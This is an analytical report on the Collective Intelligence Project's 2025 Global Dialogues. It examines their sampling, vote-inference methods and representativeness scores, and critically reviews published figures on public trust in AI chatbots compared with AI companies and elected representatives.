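# What the 2025 Global Dialogues found about trust in AI, AI companions and acceptable AI behaviour

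## How the Global Dialogues work

The Global Dialogues are recurring online consultations about artificial intelligence, run by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit research and development lab. In each round, about 1,000 people from roughly 55 to 70 countries answer questions about how they use AI, how much they trust it, and what they want it to do or not do. CIP's 2025 Index is a summary report on seven rounds, GD1 to GD7, in three parts (usage, trust and perception). CIP introduced the Index in *How the World Lives with AI*.

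CIP had run similar exercises on a smaller scale. *Sigmund Droid*, a newsletter from AI for Humanity, one of CIP's funders, mentions pilots with Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs and work with Anthropic, which trained its model Claude on a publicly written "constitution" (a list of principles). CIP went worldwide because, according to its project announcement, *Global Dialogues*, decisions about when to release a model, which principles should govern it and which languages it should serve will affect nearly everyone, but by default only a small fraction of those people make them. CIP expects this to lead to blind spots and monoculture, and it wanted a regular supply of public views that developers and governments could use. It launched the project publicly at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, after a pilot phase, according to *Democracy and AI*, its review of that year.

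### A round from questionnaire to dataset

Each round begins with the questions, which are of three kinds. Tracking questions appear in every round so that analysts can compare the answers over time. Others describe scenarios and are meant to inform how a model should respond or what a policy should allow. The rest come from outside organisations, including research labs, AI companies, governments and civil society groups. CIP invites them to submit a question and helps them word it. Most rounds also have their own theme.

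The fullest account of the next steps is *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025), a customer story published by Prolific, which recruits the respondents and so is an interested party. Software first translated the questions into seven languages, and people then made cultural adjustments. For the first round, a pilot with 20 participants tested the timing, the order of the questions and the technical links between the two companies' systems.

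Prolific maintains a panel of people who take part in paid online research. For the Global Dialogues, it groups countries into regions and gives each region a share of the places equal to its share of the world's population. Where the panel is large, it also sets quotas by sex and country. Where the panel is small, places go to anyone in the region, first come, first served, so the mix of countries there depends partly on chance. Staff monitor how quickly each group fills, advertise the study again to groups that lag, send direct messages and give unused places to other groups. In reply to a reader's question about its methods, the Collective Intelligence Project called the result a "stratified representative sample". Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, prefer "online purposive sampling", which is more careful because Prolific fills quotas with volunteers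 instead of drawing people at random, and the sample only partly matches the world's population.

Respondents then move to Remesh, a commercial platform for large text conversations, which the UN and OpenAI have also used. A session lasts about 30 minutes according to Banks, and between 15 and 60 according to CIP. A moderator or a prewritten script sends the group a series of messages to read, polls to answer, and open prompts to which people reply in their own words. The platform translates the replies so that respondents can read and judge answers written in other languages. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, a 2023 paper on such tools, puts a typical Remesh dialogue at around 30 open prompts, but at two minutes each, a 30-minute Global Dialogue could hold at most fifteen, and fewer with time for polls.

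It is unclear whether everyone takes part at the same time. Banks calls the sessions live and says Remesh can host up to 1,000 people in one conversation. But GD1 had 1,280 respondents, and he describes places reopening as groups lag and progress reports twice a week. That fits a study that people complete over several days, a format Remesh also offers. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) explains that in a live session everyone answers together and then sees how the group responded, while in an asynchronous one each person works through the script alone and judges only the answers of those who came earlier.

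A round takes one to two weeks on average from first draft to preliminary results, according to Banks. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) then publishes the findings and puts the data in an open repository on GitHub. In 2025, more than 500 people from 30 countries used the data to make research papers, benchmarks, games and poems for a CIP competition, the *Global Dialogues Challenge*.

### Two kinds of question

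A poll question offers fixed answers, and its result is the percentage of respondents who chose each one. One round included a question on whether respondents had ever felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. Agnew, CIP's research director, reports that 36.3% of the 1,023 respondents said yes and 63.7% said no.

In an open follow-up question, respondents typed what the AI had said or done to give that impression, then voted on other people's answers. Agnew reports that 49 participants agreed with "It started slowly changing its tone" and 45 with an answer about the AI giving the feedback the writer had expected. She doesn't say how many people these counts are out of. The 49 would be 13% if only the roughly 371 people who had said yes saw the question, and under 5% if all 1,023 participants did.

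CIP can break down the results of both kinds of question by segment, meaning a subgroup of respondents who share, for example, a region, language, religion or age group. For polls this again means counting answers, but for open questions it depends heavily on a statistical model.

### How the platform fills in the missing votes

When a thousand people each write an answer, nobody will read them all, so Remesh shows each person a small random selection. In about half the exercises, participants say whether they agree with an answer, and in the rest they choose the better of two. According to Remesh's *Hidden insights*, each participant sees eight to ten answers. Remesh's *How many votes were cast on an each response?* gives 15 to 20 exercises for a two-minute live question, and 10 in the Flex format once enough votes have come in.

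Picture the votes as a table with a row for each person and a column for each answer. With 1,000 of each it has a million cells. If every person passes judgment on ten answers, the respondents fill 10,000 cells, or 1%. The model estimates the other 99%, a step that Konya and colleagues call elicitation inference. It combines two sources of information:

- Voting patterns. A latent factor model, the type of method behind many film and shopping recommendations, looks for hidden dimensions along which people's votes differ. Two people who voted alike on the answers they both saw will get similar predictions for the rest.
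- Wording. A language model supplies the meaning of each answer, so that votes on one answer inform the predictions for another that makes the same point.

For each response, the platform then averages the cast and predicted votes. The result is the "percent agree" score, which Remesh's *Percent Agree* defines as an estimate of the share of participants who would agree with the response.

The two companies' accounts make it very likely that this method applies to the Global Dialogues. CIP names Remesh as its platform, Banks refers to the platform's "proprietary predictive algorithm" when he explains how moderators see answers ranked by consensus, and Remesh presents prediction as a standard part of every such question. Agnew's counts also support this. When everyone writes one answer and judges ten, each answer receives ten judgments on average, so 49 people agreeing with a single answer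 would be hard to reach from cast votes alone. Remesh says that it keeps changing the algorithm, so the 2025 version may differ from the one that Konya and colleagues described in 2023.

Ten randomly chosen votes on an evenly split answer would, by themselves, give a margin of error of about 31 percentage points either way. Any further precision in the published score comes from the model. Estimates for segments rely on even fewer votes. In a sample of 1,000, a group of 50 respondents will cast, on average, half a vote on any given answer, so the figure for that group's agreement is almost entirely a prediction. With so little data, the model may pull the group's figure towards everyone else's and understate real differences.

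A good reason to estimate votes is that some groups vote more than others, so a raw tally would give them too much weight, as *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) points out. The same paper warns that simulating votes carries significant risks, and it lists calculating the margin of error for results that include inferred votes as an unsolved problem. Until someone solves it, a percent agree score has no error bar comparable to that of a poll.

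The issue also affects the search for common ground. CIP says that it uses "bridging-based" aggregation, which favours answers that appeal across groups. In the version that Konya and colleagues used, an answer's score is the lowest agreement it gets in any segment, so an answer with 80% support overall scores only 35% if support in one region is 35%. The score thus depends on the least certain estimate in the set. Most of the figures that CIP quotes in public, such as the 43% who use AI for emotional support at least weekly, appear to come from polls, so the problem would not affect them.

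### The seven rounds

Hadfield and Konya list respondents and countries for all seven rounds. A footnote in the Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* gives dates and slightly different numbers for three of those rounds. In the table, a dash marks a detail missing from these sources, and "inferred" marks a date that follows from other evidence.

| Round | Date | Theme | Respondents (Hadfield and Konya's list) | Respondents (CIP's footnote) | Countries |
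|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD1 | Late 2024 (inferred) | Fears, dreams and hopes about AI | 1,280 | – | about 60 |
| GD2 | Early 2025 (inferred) | – | 1,105 | – | about 55 |
| GD3 | March 2025 | – | 971 | 986 | 63 |
| GD4 | May 2025 | Human–AI relationships | 1,050 | 1,058 | 57 |
| GD5 | Between May and August 2025 (inferred) | – | 1,057 | – | about 60 |
| GD6 | August 2025 | – | 1,037 | 1,032 | about 60 |
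| GD7 | Late 2025 (inferred) | – | 1,022 | – | 65 |

The theme given here for GD1 comes from a library entry for the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues on AI* (2025). GD1's date is a guess. The Collective Intelligence Project had a Global Dialogues dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, by 17 December 2024, and its annual review counts six dialogues in 2025, which leaves one of the seven for 2024.

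CIP's footnote lists 15 more respondents than Hadfield and Konya do for GD3 and eight more for GD4, but five fewer for GD6, so stricter data cleaning on one side cannot explain all three differences. These differences are at most 1.5% of a round and will hardly change the percentages.

CIP's totals are harder to reconcile. The seven rounds in the table add up to 7,522 respondents. *How the World Lives with AI* gives a total of more than 6,000, which is correct but low, while *Democracy and AI* gives over 10,000 for six dialogues, which is more than all seven rounds combined. CIP also cites 70 countries, or sometimes more than 70, but the highest count for a single round is 65. For GD4, CIP's article gives 70 countries, while the paper by Hadfield, who also writes from a CIP address, gives 57. The larger figure may be the number of countries that have appeared across all rounds.

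### In what sense respondents deliberate

CIP distinguishes the dialogues from ordinary polls, saying in *Democracy and AI* that they bring out "considered judgments after exposure to tradeoffs, disagreement, and collective reasoning". Deliberation usually means that people give one another reasons, answer objections and may change their minds as a result. A citizens' assembly works this way, with expert briefings and days of discussion.

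A Remesh session provides part of this by having respondents read what strangers think, sometimes strangers on another continent, and take a position on it. In a live session, they also learn what share of the group agreed with their own answer. They cannot reply, ask what someone meant or defend themselves. Konya and colleagues list this "impersonal interaction" among the limits of their method, though they chose it deliberately to reduce bias. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) criticises Remesh and similar systems more directly, saying that voting lets participants "minimally engage" with the perspectives of others.

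The argument for accepting such a limited form of deliberation is that it takes less time and money. Assemblies can take months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Konya and colleagues ran their whole process, three dialogues with over 1,500 Americans in total, in two weeks for around $10,000.

They also looked for signs that people changed their minds. Before and after some of the dialogues, they asked whether the public has insights that could guide how AI assistants answer difficult questions, and the share saying yes rose every time. Support for a draft policy also rose after participants went through it clause by clause. The paper calls this basic evidence, which seems right. Participants had a reason to say yes to the first question after spending their time supplying such insights, and the second result may owe more to reading the policy than to hearing from other people.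 Without a comparison group, neither result shows that exposure to other views caused the change. Those dialogues also gave participants teaching material on a single issue, whereas a Global Dialogue has to fit tracking questions, partners' questions and a theme into about half an hour.

The order of the session also matters for poll questions. Participants answer a poll placed before the first open prompt much as they would in any other online survey, but by the time they reach a later poll they have read at least a few other people's views.

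## Whom the respondents represent

The Collective Intelligence Project calls its respondents "a representative sample of the globe" in its *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, the web page that presents the report's main findings. This could mean, among other things, that the sample filled its quotas, so that a region with 8.5% of the world's people supplied 8.5% of the respondents. It could also mean that the sample matches the population on several characteristics at once, so that it includes the right proportion of Indian women in their fifties as well as the right proportions of Indians, of women and of people in their fifties.

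Quotas and matching demographics cannot guarantee that the respondents answered as the world's population would have, although most readers will probably take the phrase to mean this. If people who join online panels think differently from neighbours of the same age and sex, the answers will be biased however closely the sample's demographics match the population's.

### What the quotas fix

Banks gives the example of Southeast Asia, which gets 8.5% of the places, or 85 in a round of 1,000 people. If Prolific fills those places first come, first served, most of the 85 people could come from one or two countries. Banks mentions no quotas for age, education or living in a town or a village.

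Even the regional shares can miss their targets in a given round, because unfilled places go to other groups, which makes the sample less representative of the world's population.

### The Global Representativeness Index

Hadfield and Konya created the Global Representativeness Index (GRI) to measure how much a sample's make-up differs from the population's. Both have an interest in the Global Dialogues, since Hadfield works for CIP and Konya for Remesh (Hadfield and Konya, 2025). The scores they published are nonetheless rather poor.

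The calculation starts by sorting people into groups, such as women aged 25 to 34 in India. Each group has a share of the sample, *p*, and a share of the population, *q*. The GRI is 1 minus half the sum of the absolute differences between them:

GRI = 1 − ½ Σ |*p* − *q*|

Suppose that groups A, B and C make up 50%, 30% and 20% of a population, but 30%, 30% and 40% of a sample. The differences are 20, 0 and 20 percentage points. Half their sum is 20 points, or 0.2, and subtracting this from 1 gives a GRI of 0.8. Halving the sum avoids counting the same mismatch twice, since each extra person in one group means one too few in another. A GRI of 0.8 means that 20% of the sample would have to be replaced with people from other groups to match the population.

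An analyst can correct for this by weighting. Each answer from group A would count 1.67 times (50 divided by 30), and each answer from group C would count half. The weighted result has the right balance of groups but is less precise, because it depends more heavily on fewer people. The design effect is the factor by which weighting increases the variance of an estimate. It equals the sum of *q*²/*p* over all groups, which in the example is 0.833 + 0.3 + 0.1, or about 1.23. Dividing the 1,000 respondents by 1.23 gives an effective sample size of about 811, meaning that the weighted survey is as precise as a simple random sample of that size.

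Having too few people from a group reduces precision much more than having too many. If a group makes up 10% of the population but 1% of the sample, and everyone else forms a single group, the GRI is 0.91 and the design effect is 1.82, so 1,000 respondents give an effective sample size of 550. If the group instead makes up 1% of the population and 10% of the sample, the GRI is still 0.91, but the effective sample size is about 917. For this reason, Hadfield and Konya want survey researchers to publish both measures.

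### How the Global Dialogues score

The table gives average scores for the Global Dialogues and for the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey with about 57,600 respondents per wave. The last column shows the best score that could be expected from a perfectly allocated sample of 1,000, where Hadfield and Konya calculated one. The scores for age and for urban or rural residence come from the Collective Intelligence Project's results page for the index. That page leaves out GD7 and includes a later round, GD8.

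| Characteristic | Global Dialogues | World Values Survey | Best possible with 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.99 | 0.98 | – |
| Continent | 0.83 | 0.67 | – |
| Religion | 0.81 | 0.75 | – |
| Age group | 0.71 | 0.83 | – |
| Urban or rural | 0.63 | 0.85 | – |
| Country | 0.60 | 0.31 | – |
| Country and religion | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| Country and urban or rural | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
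| Country, gender and age | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.79 |

CIP's sample has almost exactly the right balance of men and women and a fairly good spread over the continents. It scores 0.76 on the UN's 22 world regions, which means that about a quarter of respondents would have to come from other regions for the spread to be right. Prolific sets its quotas by region but may draw its regions differently, which would explain part of the mismatch. Passing on unfilled places probably explains some of the rest.

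With only two groups, the score of 0.63 for urban or rural residence means that the rural share of the sample is 37 percentage points too low. Roughly 45% of the world's people live in rural areas, according to the UN's 2018 estimates, so only about 8% of respondents can be rural.

These scores have hardly changed over time. The score for country, gender and age together stayed between 0.33 and 0.36 in all seven rounds of the 2025 Index, and was 0.30 in GD8, which had only 904 respondents.

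Hadfield and Konya argue that the score of 0.34 is less alarming than it sounds. A sample of 1,000 can't match the world's population across 2,699 combinations of country, gender and age, most of which contain less than a thousandth of the world's people. Even a perfectly allocated sample would score only 0.79, so the Global Dialogues achieve 43% of the possible maximum. The World Values Survey scores lower, with far more respondents. Hadfield and Konya add that a low score can result from a deliberate choice, such as including extra people from certain countries to compare them.

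The point about the ceiling holds for the finest breakdown, but it doesn't justify the score of 0.60 for country alone. A sample of 1,000 can reach 0.95 on country combined with urban or rural residence, and merging groups never lowers a GRI, so it could reach at least 0.95 on country. About 40% of the respondents would have to come from other countries for the sample to match the world's population. The argument about purpose is also weak here, because CIP set out to represent the world rather than compare a few chosen countries.

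### How much precision remains

Hadfield and Konya report that weighting by country, gender and age gives an average design effect of 3.04 and an average effective sample of 189, from about 1,075 respondents per round. On an evenly split question, a simple random sample of 189 people has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, compared with 3 for a sample of 1,075. Weighting by country and urban or rural residence reduces the effective sample further, to about 96, because so few rural people take part that their answers need very large weights.

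The figure of 189 may be too low. Dividing 1,075 by 3.04 gives about 354. Hadfield and Konya get a lower number because they also multiply by a coverage factor, the share of respondents who belong to a group that also appears in the population statistics. Their results imply a factor of just over half, which is puzzling because the UN statistics cover 237 countries and areas, and nearly every adult should belong to one of the groups. They don't explain why the factor is so low, and the formula in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Methodology*, the online guide to the index, doesn't include one. Without the coverage factor, the margin of error would be about 5 points.

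Neither version accounts for groups from which nobody took part, because weighting cannot add the views of people who are missing. These groups include whole countries, since each round covered only about 60.

### Whether CIP weights its percentages

The effective sample size describes results after weighting, but it is unclear whether CIP's percentages are weighted. Neither the Index page nor *How the World Lives with AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's post about it, mentions weights. Hadfield and Konya describe weighting as something an analyst can do, but don't say that CIP does it. A figure such as 58% is therefore probably the plain share of respondents who gave that answer.

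If it is right, the published figures still have a margin of sampling error of about 3 points, but the unbalanced sample can also push them away from the true value. If 40% of group A, 50% of group B and 80% of group C in the three-group example say yes to a question, the true figure for the population is 51%. The sample, which has twice as many people from group C as it should, gives 59%.

This error is at most 1 minus the GRI, multiplied by the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest figures. In the example, the limit is 0.2 times 40 points, or 8 points, which equals the actual error. The Global Dialogues score 0.60 on country, so on a question where countries range from 30% to 70%, the wrong mix of countries could shift the overall result by up to 16 points. The error will usually be much smaller, because it reaches the limit only if every country with too many respondents is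 at one extreme and every country with too few is at the other.

Weighting by region or country would remove some of this error but widen the margin of error. CIP could publish both weighted and unweighted results so readers could see which findings depend on the mix of countries.

### The comparison with the World Values Survey

The Global Dialogues have a higher Global Representativeness Index (GRI) than the World Values Survey, which isn't a convenience sample. Hadfield and Konya themselves describe it as a probability survey, in which chance decides whom the interviewers approach. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) nevertheless takes the higher GRI as evidence that its own design is better. The project's home page, *Global Representativeness Index*, has the heading "Deliberate design beats raw sample size", and CIP's results page makes a similar claim about "convenience sampling",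 the use of whoever is easiest to reach.

The Global Dialogues score higher mainly because they include more countries, about 59 per round compared with about 40 in the World Values Survey. That survey also interviews similar numbers of people in large and small countries, which makes sense for comparing nations but lowers its global score. It is better balanced than the Global Dialogues by age and urban–rural residence. Although its GRI is lower, at 0.195, its average effective sample on country, gender and age is 5,695, about 30 times the Global Dialogues' 189.

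It also has an advantage that neither number measures. Hadfield and Konya acknowledge that a sample with a high GRI can still give biased estimates if the people within each group are not randomly selected. A random selection of Kenyan women in their thirties includes some who have no internet connection and some who would never fill in a survey for money, as long as they agree to an interview. A panel such as Prolific's includes neither group.

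### Panel members use AI more than other people

People who do paid tasks online may use AI more than their neighbours do, which is a concern for a survey about AI. Gallup's World Poll now offers a way to check this. In September 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) presented results from the first 37 countries of a survey on AI that will eventually cover 140. Gallup selected people at random and interviewed at least 1,000 in each country, face to face, by phone or online.

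Cave's *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds* reports that in the median country, 57% of people had never tried AI. In the United States, 32% had never tried it and 23% used it every day. In Vietnam, 12% used it every day. *বাংলাদেশে ৬৪% মানুষ এআই সম্পর্কে জানে না* ("64% of people in Bangladesh do not know about AI"), an article in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, reports that 64.2% of people in Bangladesh had not heard of AI, a further 25.7% had heard of it but never used it, and 1.8% used it daily. It also reports that the share who had ever used AI was about 20% in Nigeria, 23% in Kenya and 29% in Indonesia. Singapore had the highest rate of daily use, at 46%.

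By contrast, Banks reports that about half the respondents in the first Global Dialogues used AI daily by choice, at work or at home. On this measure, respondents meant to represent the world in early 2025 used AI at least as much as people in Singapore did in mid-2026.

Some of the difference may come from the wording. Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that Gallup defines AI by common uses, such as writing text or making images, and names specific tools. A respondent who counts a search engine or a phone's voice assistant as AI will report more use. Wording is unlikely to explain the whole gap, especially as Gallup asked a year later, when more people had had a chance to try AI.

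The gap matters most for CIP's figures on how people use AI. CIP reports that 67% of people use AI for emotional support at least monthly. Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used generative AI for any purpose between April and June 2026. This estimate is rough, because Microsoft bases it on the use of its own products and on population and internet data. But the true share would have to be more than three times as high for 67% of the world's people to be using AI for emotional support. CIP's percentage can describe only its respondents and people like them, who are online and mostly already use AI.

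Demographic differences explain part of this. Pew Research Center's *Who has heard or read a lot about AI* (2026), another survey of 37 countries, found that people with more education were more likely to have heard a lot about AI in every country, and people with higher incomes in nearly every country. In Spain, 50% of people with higher incomes had heard a lot about AI, compared with 25% of those with lower incomes. A panel with too many educated city dwellers will therefore have too many people who have heard a lot about AI, even if it has the right number of people from each country.

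### What this does to opinions

It is less clear that having too many AI users in a sample would distort answers about hopes and fears. Cave reports that 68% of daily users in the United States were worried about AI, compared with 80% of less frequent users and 74% of people who had never used it. Weighting these figures by Gallup's shares for each group suggests that about 75% of Americans would be worried. A sample split evenly between daily and less frequent users, with no non-users, would give 74%. The results are close because non-users are about as worried as average, and the lower level of worry among daily users nearly offsets the higher level among less frequent users.

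But panel members may differ from other people in more than how often they use AI. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* tested this in the United States in late 2024 by giving the same survey to 1,510 people from Prolific and 1,099 recruited through Ipsos and other panels. The researchers chose Prolific's "Representative Sample" option, which sets quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation. Ipsos also matched the census on education and income.

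Answers from the Prolific and Ipsos samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions. Among Prolific respondents, 64% had had a conversation with an AI or robot, compared with 29% of Ipsos respondents. The Prolific respondents also saw less risk in AI, had less moral concern for AI systems, and were less likely to support a ban on developing sentient AI (57% compared with 66%).

The researchers found that age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI mostly didn't account for the differences in attitude. These characteristics explained only 4% of the gap in moral concern, and adjusting for them would have widened the gap on several other measures. Weighting the Global Dialogues by the same characteristics would therefore probably leave much of the bias.

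The direction of the bias also varies by question. In the Prolific sample, 11% believed that sentient AIs already exist, compared with 17% of the Ipsos sample. CIP found that a third of respondents have felt that an AI understood their emotions or seemed conscious. That figure could therefore be too low for people who use AI, even though panels overrepresent them. The comparison is loose because CIP asked about an experience rather than a belief.

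The study is a limited guide to the Global Dialogues. It covers only the United States, and the Ipsos sample also comes from survey panels, so the Ipsos answers are an imperfect standard. Panel members probably differ more from the rest of the population in countries where far fewer people are online than in the United States. In Bangladesh, about four in ten households have nobody who uses the internet, according to official statistics cited by Prothom Alo.

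The absence of people who know about AI but don't use it matters most. Lau and Nugroho report that many non-users gave reasoned answers when Gallup tested its draft questions on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Gallup doesn't ask people who have never heard of AI any more questions about it, so even a random sample leaves out their opinions.

Chatbots could also distort the answers more directly if panel members use them to write replies to open questions. Banks says that Prolific ensures data quality through "rigorous verification", but he doesn't estimate how many replies are AI-written. Panel members have less reason to use a chatbot for poll questions, where choosing an option takes less time than consulting one, but software that completes whole surveys by itself would affect both kinds of question.

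## Trust in chatbots, AI companies and institutions

In the Global Dialogues, respondents rate how far they trust AI chatbots to act in their best interests and how far they trust AI companies to do what is right, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*. The question about faith and community leaders uses the same wording as the one about chatbots. These questions cover only part of what trusting an AI system can mean, which includes believing its answers, thinking it safe or having confidence in the company behind it.

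Acting in someone's best interests and doing what is right are different standards. A chatbot can meet the first by helping someone with a tax form, whatever the effect on anyone else, but a company that does what is right also has to treat its workers, competitors and the public properly. Neither question is about whether a chatbot's answers are true, so a respondent who checks every answer can still say they trust the chatbot.

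### The ranking

Agnew gives most of the Collective Intelligence Project's (CIP) trust figures for 2025 but doesn't name the survey round. She doesn't give the share who distrust faith and community leaders, but CIP puts it 13.3 percentage points above the share who distrust chatbots, which makes it 28.8%. *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* (Slachmuijlder, 2025) reports the figure for elected representatives, which comes from GD4. CIP's *Built on Shared Knowledge* adds results from GD8, which surveyed 1,041 people in 2026.

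| Person or organisation | Standard in the question | Trust | Distrust | Round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family doctors | – | above chatbots | – | 2025 |
| Public research institutions | – | 70% | – | GD8 |
| AI chatbots | act in your best interests | 56.6% | 15.5% | 2025 |
| Small businesses | – | 52% | – | GD8 |
| Faith and community leaders | act in your best interests | 44.2% | 28.8% | 2025 |
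| AI companies | do what is right | 34.6% | 36.9% | 2025 |
| Elected representatives | act in your best interests | 28% | – | GD4 |
| Government | do what is right | 27% | 56% | GD8 |
| Civil servants and social media platforms | – | among the lowest | – | GD6 |

More than a quarter of respondents neither trust nor distrust chatbots, and the share is also above a quarter for faith and community leaders and for AI companies. Among those who either trust or distrust each one, 79% trust chatbots, 61% trust faith and community leaders and 48% trust AI companies.

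The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) has given conflicting accounts of where chatbots rank in trust. According to its snapshot, which covers GD3 to GD6, people trust both family doctors and public research institutions more than chatbots. But *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, CIP's post about GD6, ranks chatbots second, after family doctors. CIP told a reader that the findings in that post came from a single round.

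Trust in research institutions was 70% in GD8, well above any figure that CIP has published for chatbots. The GD6 question therefore probably didn't include research institutions, or the post left them out of its summary, although GD6 respondents may have trusted them less than chatbots.

### Why the figure for chatbots varies

CIP and organisations that write about its work give four different figures for trust in chatbots. Two come from newsletters by Project Liberty, which promotes human agency in technology. *Who do you trust more* (2025) gives 58%, and *Five AI paradoxes* (2026) gives 55%.

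| Trust in chatbots | Trust in AI companies | Difference | Where the figure appears | Rounds covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 35% | 23 points | Slachmuijlder; Project Liberty in 2025 | GD4 |
| 56.6% | 34.6% | 22 points | Agnew | not stated |
| 55% | about 34% | 21 points | 2025 Index; Project Liberty in 2026 | probably an average over the year |
| 50% | – | – | CIP's article on emotional support | GD3, GD4 and GD6 |

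Sampling error could explain the spread from 55% to 58%, since each round's figure has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

The 50% figure is harder to explain. The Collective Intelligence Project says in a footnote that the figure combines three rounds, including GD4. If 58% of GD4's respondents trusted chatbots, the average for the other two rounds must have been only about 46%. And if the 55% is an average over all seven rounds, the remaining four must have averaged 58% or 59%.

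Trust may have moved that much between rounds, or CIP may have used different denominators. If about 12% of respondents skipped the question, 56.6% of those who answered would be 50% of the whole sample. The article may also have rounded to "half". CIP could clear this up by publishing the figure for each round and the number of people who answered.

### Do most people trust chatbots more than politicians?

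The best-known result of the Global Dialogues is that "58% of people trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives", as the Collective Intelligence Project puts it on the Index page. The press also reported the claim, for example in CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026).

The number almost certainly comes from GD4, where 58% of respondents said they trusted their chatbot and 28% said they trusted elected officials. Slachmuijlder, Project Liberty and AI for Humanity report these as two separate results, but the Index page presents them as if each respondent had compared the two.

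The comparison doesn't follow from the two totals, because they don't show how many people trust both. The table gives three ways 100 respondents could produce the same totals.

| | Nobody trusts both | The two answers are unrelated | Everyone who trusts representatives also trusts chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust both | 0 | 16 | 28 |
| Trust only the chatbot | 58 | 42 | 30 |
| Trust only representatives | 28 | 12 | 0 |
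| Trust neither | 14 | 30 | 42 |

The totals therefore show only that at least 30% of respondents trust the chatbot but not their representatives. The share would be 58% only if nobody trusted both, which is very unlikely. If some people are generally more trusting than others, the true figure is probably below 42%.

But the claim is about trusting one *more* than the other, which someone can do without trusting either. For example, a respondent who distrusts politicians but is neutral about chatbots still trusts chatbots more. In GD8, 56% distrusted their government, while 15.5% distrusted chatbots in 2025. Even if everyone who distrusted chatbots also distrusted their government, about 40% of people would distrust their government but not chatbots, and so would rate chatbots higher.

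If answers are grouped into trust, distrust and neither, the upper limit is 73%, because the other 27% trust the government and so can't place chatbots in a higher group. Both limits are rough, because the calculation combines different rounds and treats the government as a stand-in for elected representatives. Within these limits, the headline figure could be about right, or it could be too high or too low by 15 points or more.

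If the same people answered both questions in GD4, anyone could use CIP's open dataset to count how many rated chatbots above representatives, how many rated them below and how many rated them the same.

Slachmuijlder makes a smaller mistake with the same figures when she writes that "thirty percent more people" trust their chatbot than their representative. The difference is 30 percentage points, and a little over twice as many people trust their chatbot as trust their representative.

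When respondents are asked for a direct comparison, chatbots have a smaller lead or none. CleanTechnica reports that CIP asked who would weigh respondents' interests more fairly in a decision affecting their daily life. Almost 40% chose an AI system and about 31% chose a person. That lead of roughly 9 points is much smaller than the 30-point gap between the GD4 totals, although "a person" could be someone more trustworthy than a politician.

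*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, a newsletter article, reports that American voters, by contrast, more often considered information from candidates more accurate than AI-generated information (36%) than the reverse (14%). Another 36% said neither was accurate.

### Whether AI would make better decisions

CIP also asks whether AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than their government representatives. This question does contain a comparison, and far fewer than 58% say yes. The figure was 37% in the Index and 38% in the article that combined three rounds. In GD8, 38% agreed, 28% disagreed and about a third did neither.

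In every result that the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) has published, a minority of people agree that AI could make better decisions, though more agree than disagree, at least in GD8. These figures don't support the statement in CIP's snapshot that "the global public consistently reported" this view.

The question also differs from the one about trust because it concerns ability. Someone may believe that a chatbot acts in their interest but lacks the judgement to run a public service. Others may think AI could make better decisions than their current representatives because they have a very low opinion of those representatives. Since 58% trust chatbots and 38% agree that AI could make better decisions, at least 20% of respondents trust chatbots but don't agree with that claim.

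In the ninth round, GD9, the Collective Intelligence Project found that 36.6% of respondents thought AI could make better decisions than elected representatives, but few wanted it to decide for them. When asked how community decisions should be made, only 3.7% of all respondents chose an AI deciding on their behalf. That is at most about one in ten of those who thought AI could decide better. Another 8.4% chose giving the decision to a human. The most popular option, at 49.7%, was for people to decide for themselves with an AI helping them to understand the issues.

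*Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* describes a similar attitude in the UK and Japan, where people accept members of parliament using AI as a tool but strongly resist handing democratic decisions to it.

### What Ipsos and Pew found

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), compiles results from larger international surveys. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025, around the time of GD3. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports on a survey from that spring, which asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI.

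| Survey | Whom or what people trust, and to do what | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogues | AI chatbots, to act in your best interests | 50–58% |
| Ipsos | AI, not to discriminate or show bias | 55% |
| Global Dialogues | AI companies, to do what is right | 34–35% |
| Ipsos | Companies that use AI, to protect personal data | 48% |
| Global Dialogues | Elected representatives, to act in your best interests | 28% |
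| Ipsos | Your own government, to regulate AI responsibly | 54% |
| Pew | The European Union, to regulate AI effectively | 53% (median country) |
| Pew | The United States, to regulate AI effectively | 37% (median country) |
| Pew | China, to regulate AI effectively | 27% (median country) |

CIP's and Ipsos's figures for AI are close, but their figures for governments are not. In the Ipsos survey, people trusted their own government to regulate AI about as much as they trusted AI not to discriminate. The Ipsos results alone would not support a headline about trust moving from politicians to machines.

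Part of the difference must come from the questions. People may have a low opinion of their representatives and still expect the state to regulate a new technology reasonably well. "Government" can also mean regulators and courts, not only politicians. The surveys also covered different mixes of countries, and Ipsos found large differences between countries.

Two surveys from the first half of 2025 show how much such details can matter. Ipsos found that 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI *responsibly*, while Pew found that 44% trusted it to do so *effectively*. Wording may not explain the whole 13-point gap, because the two organisations also recruit people and offer answers in different ways.

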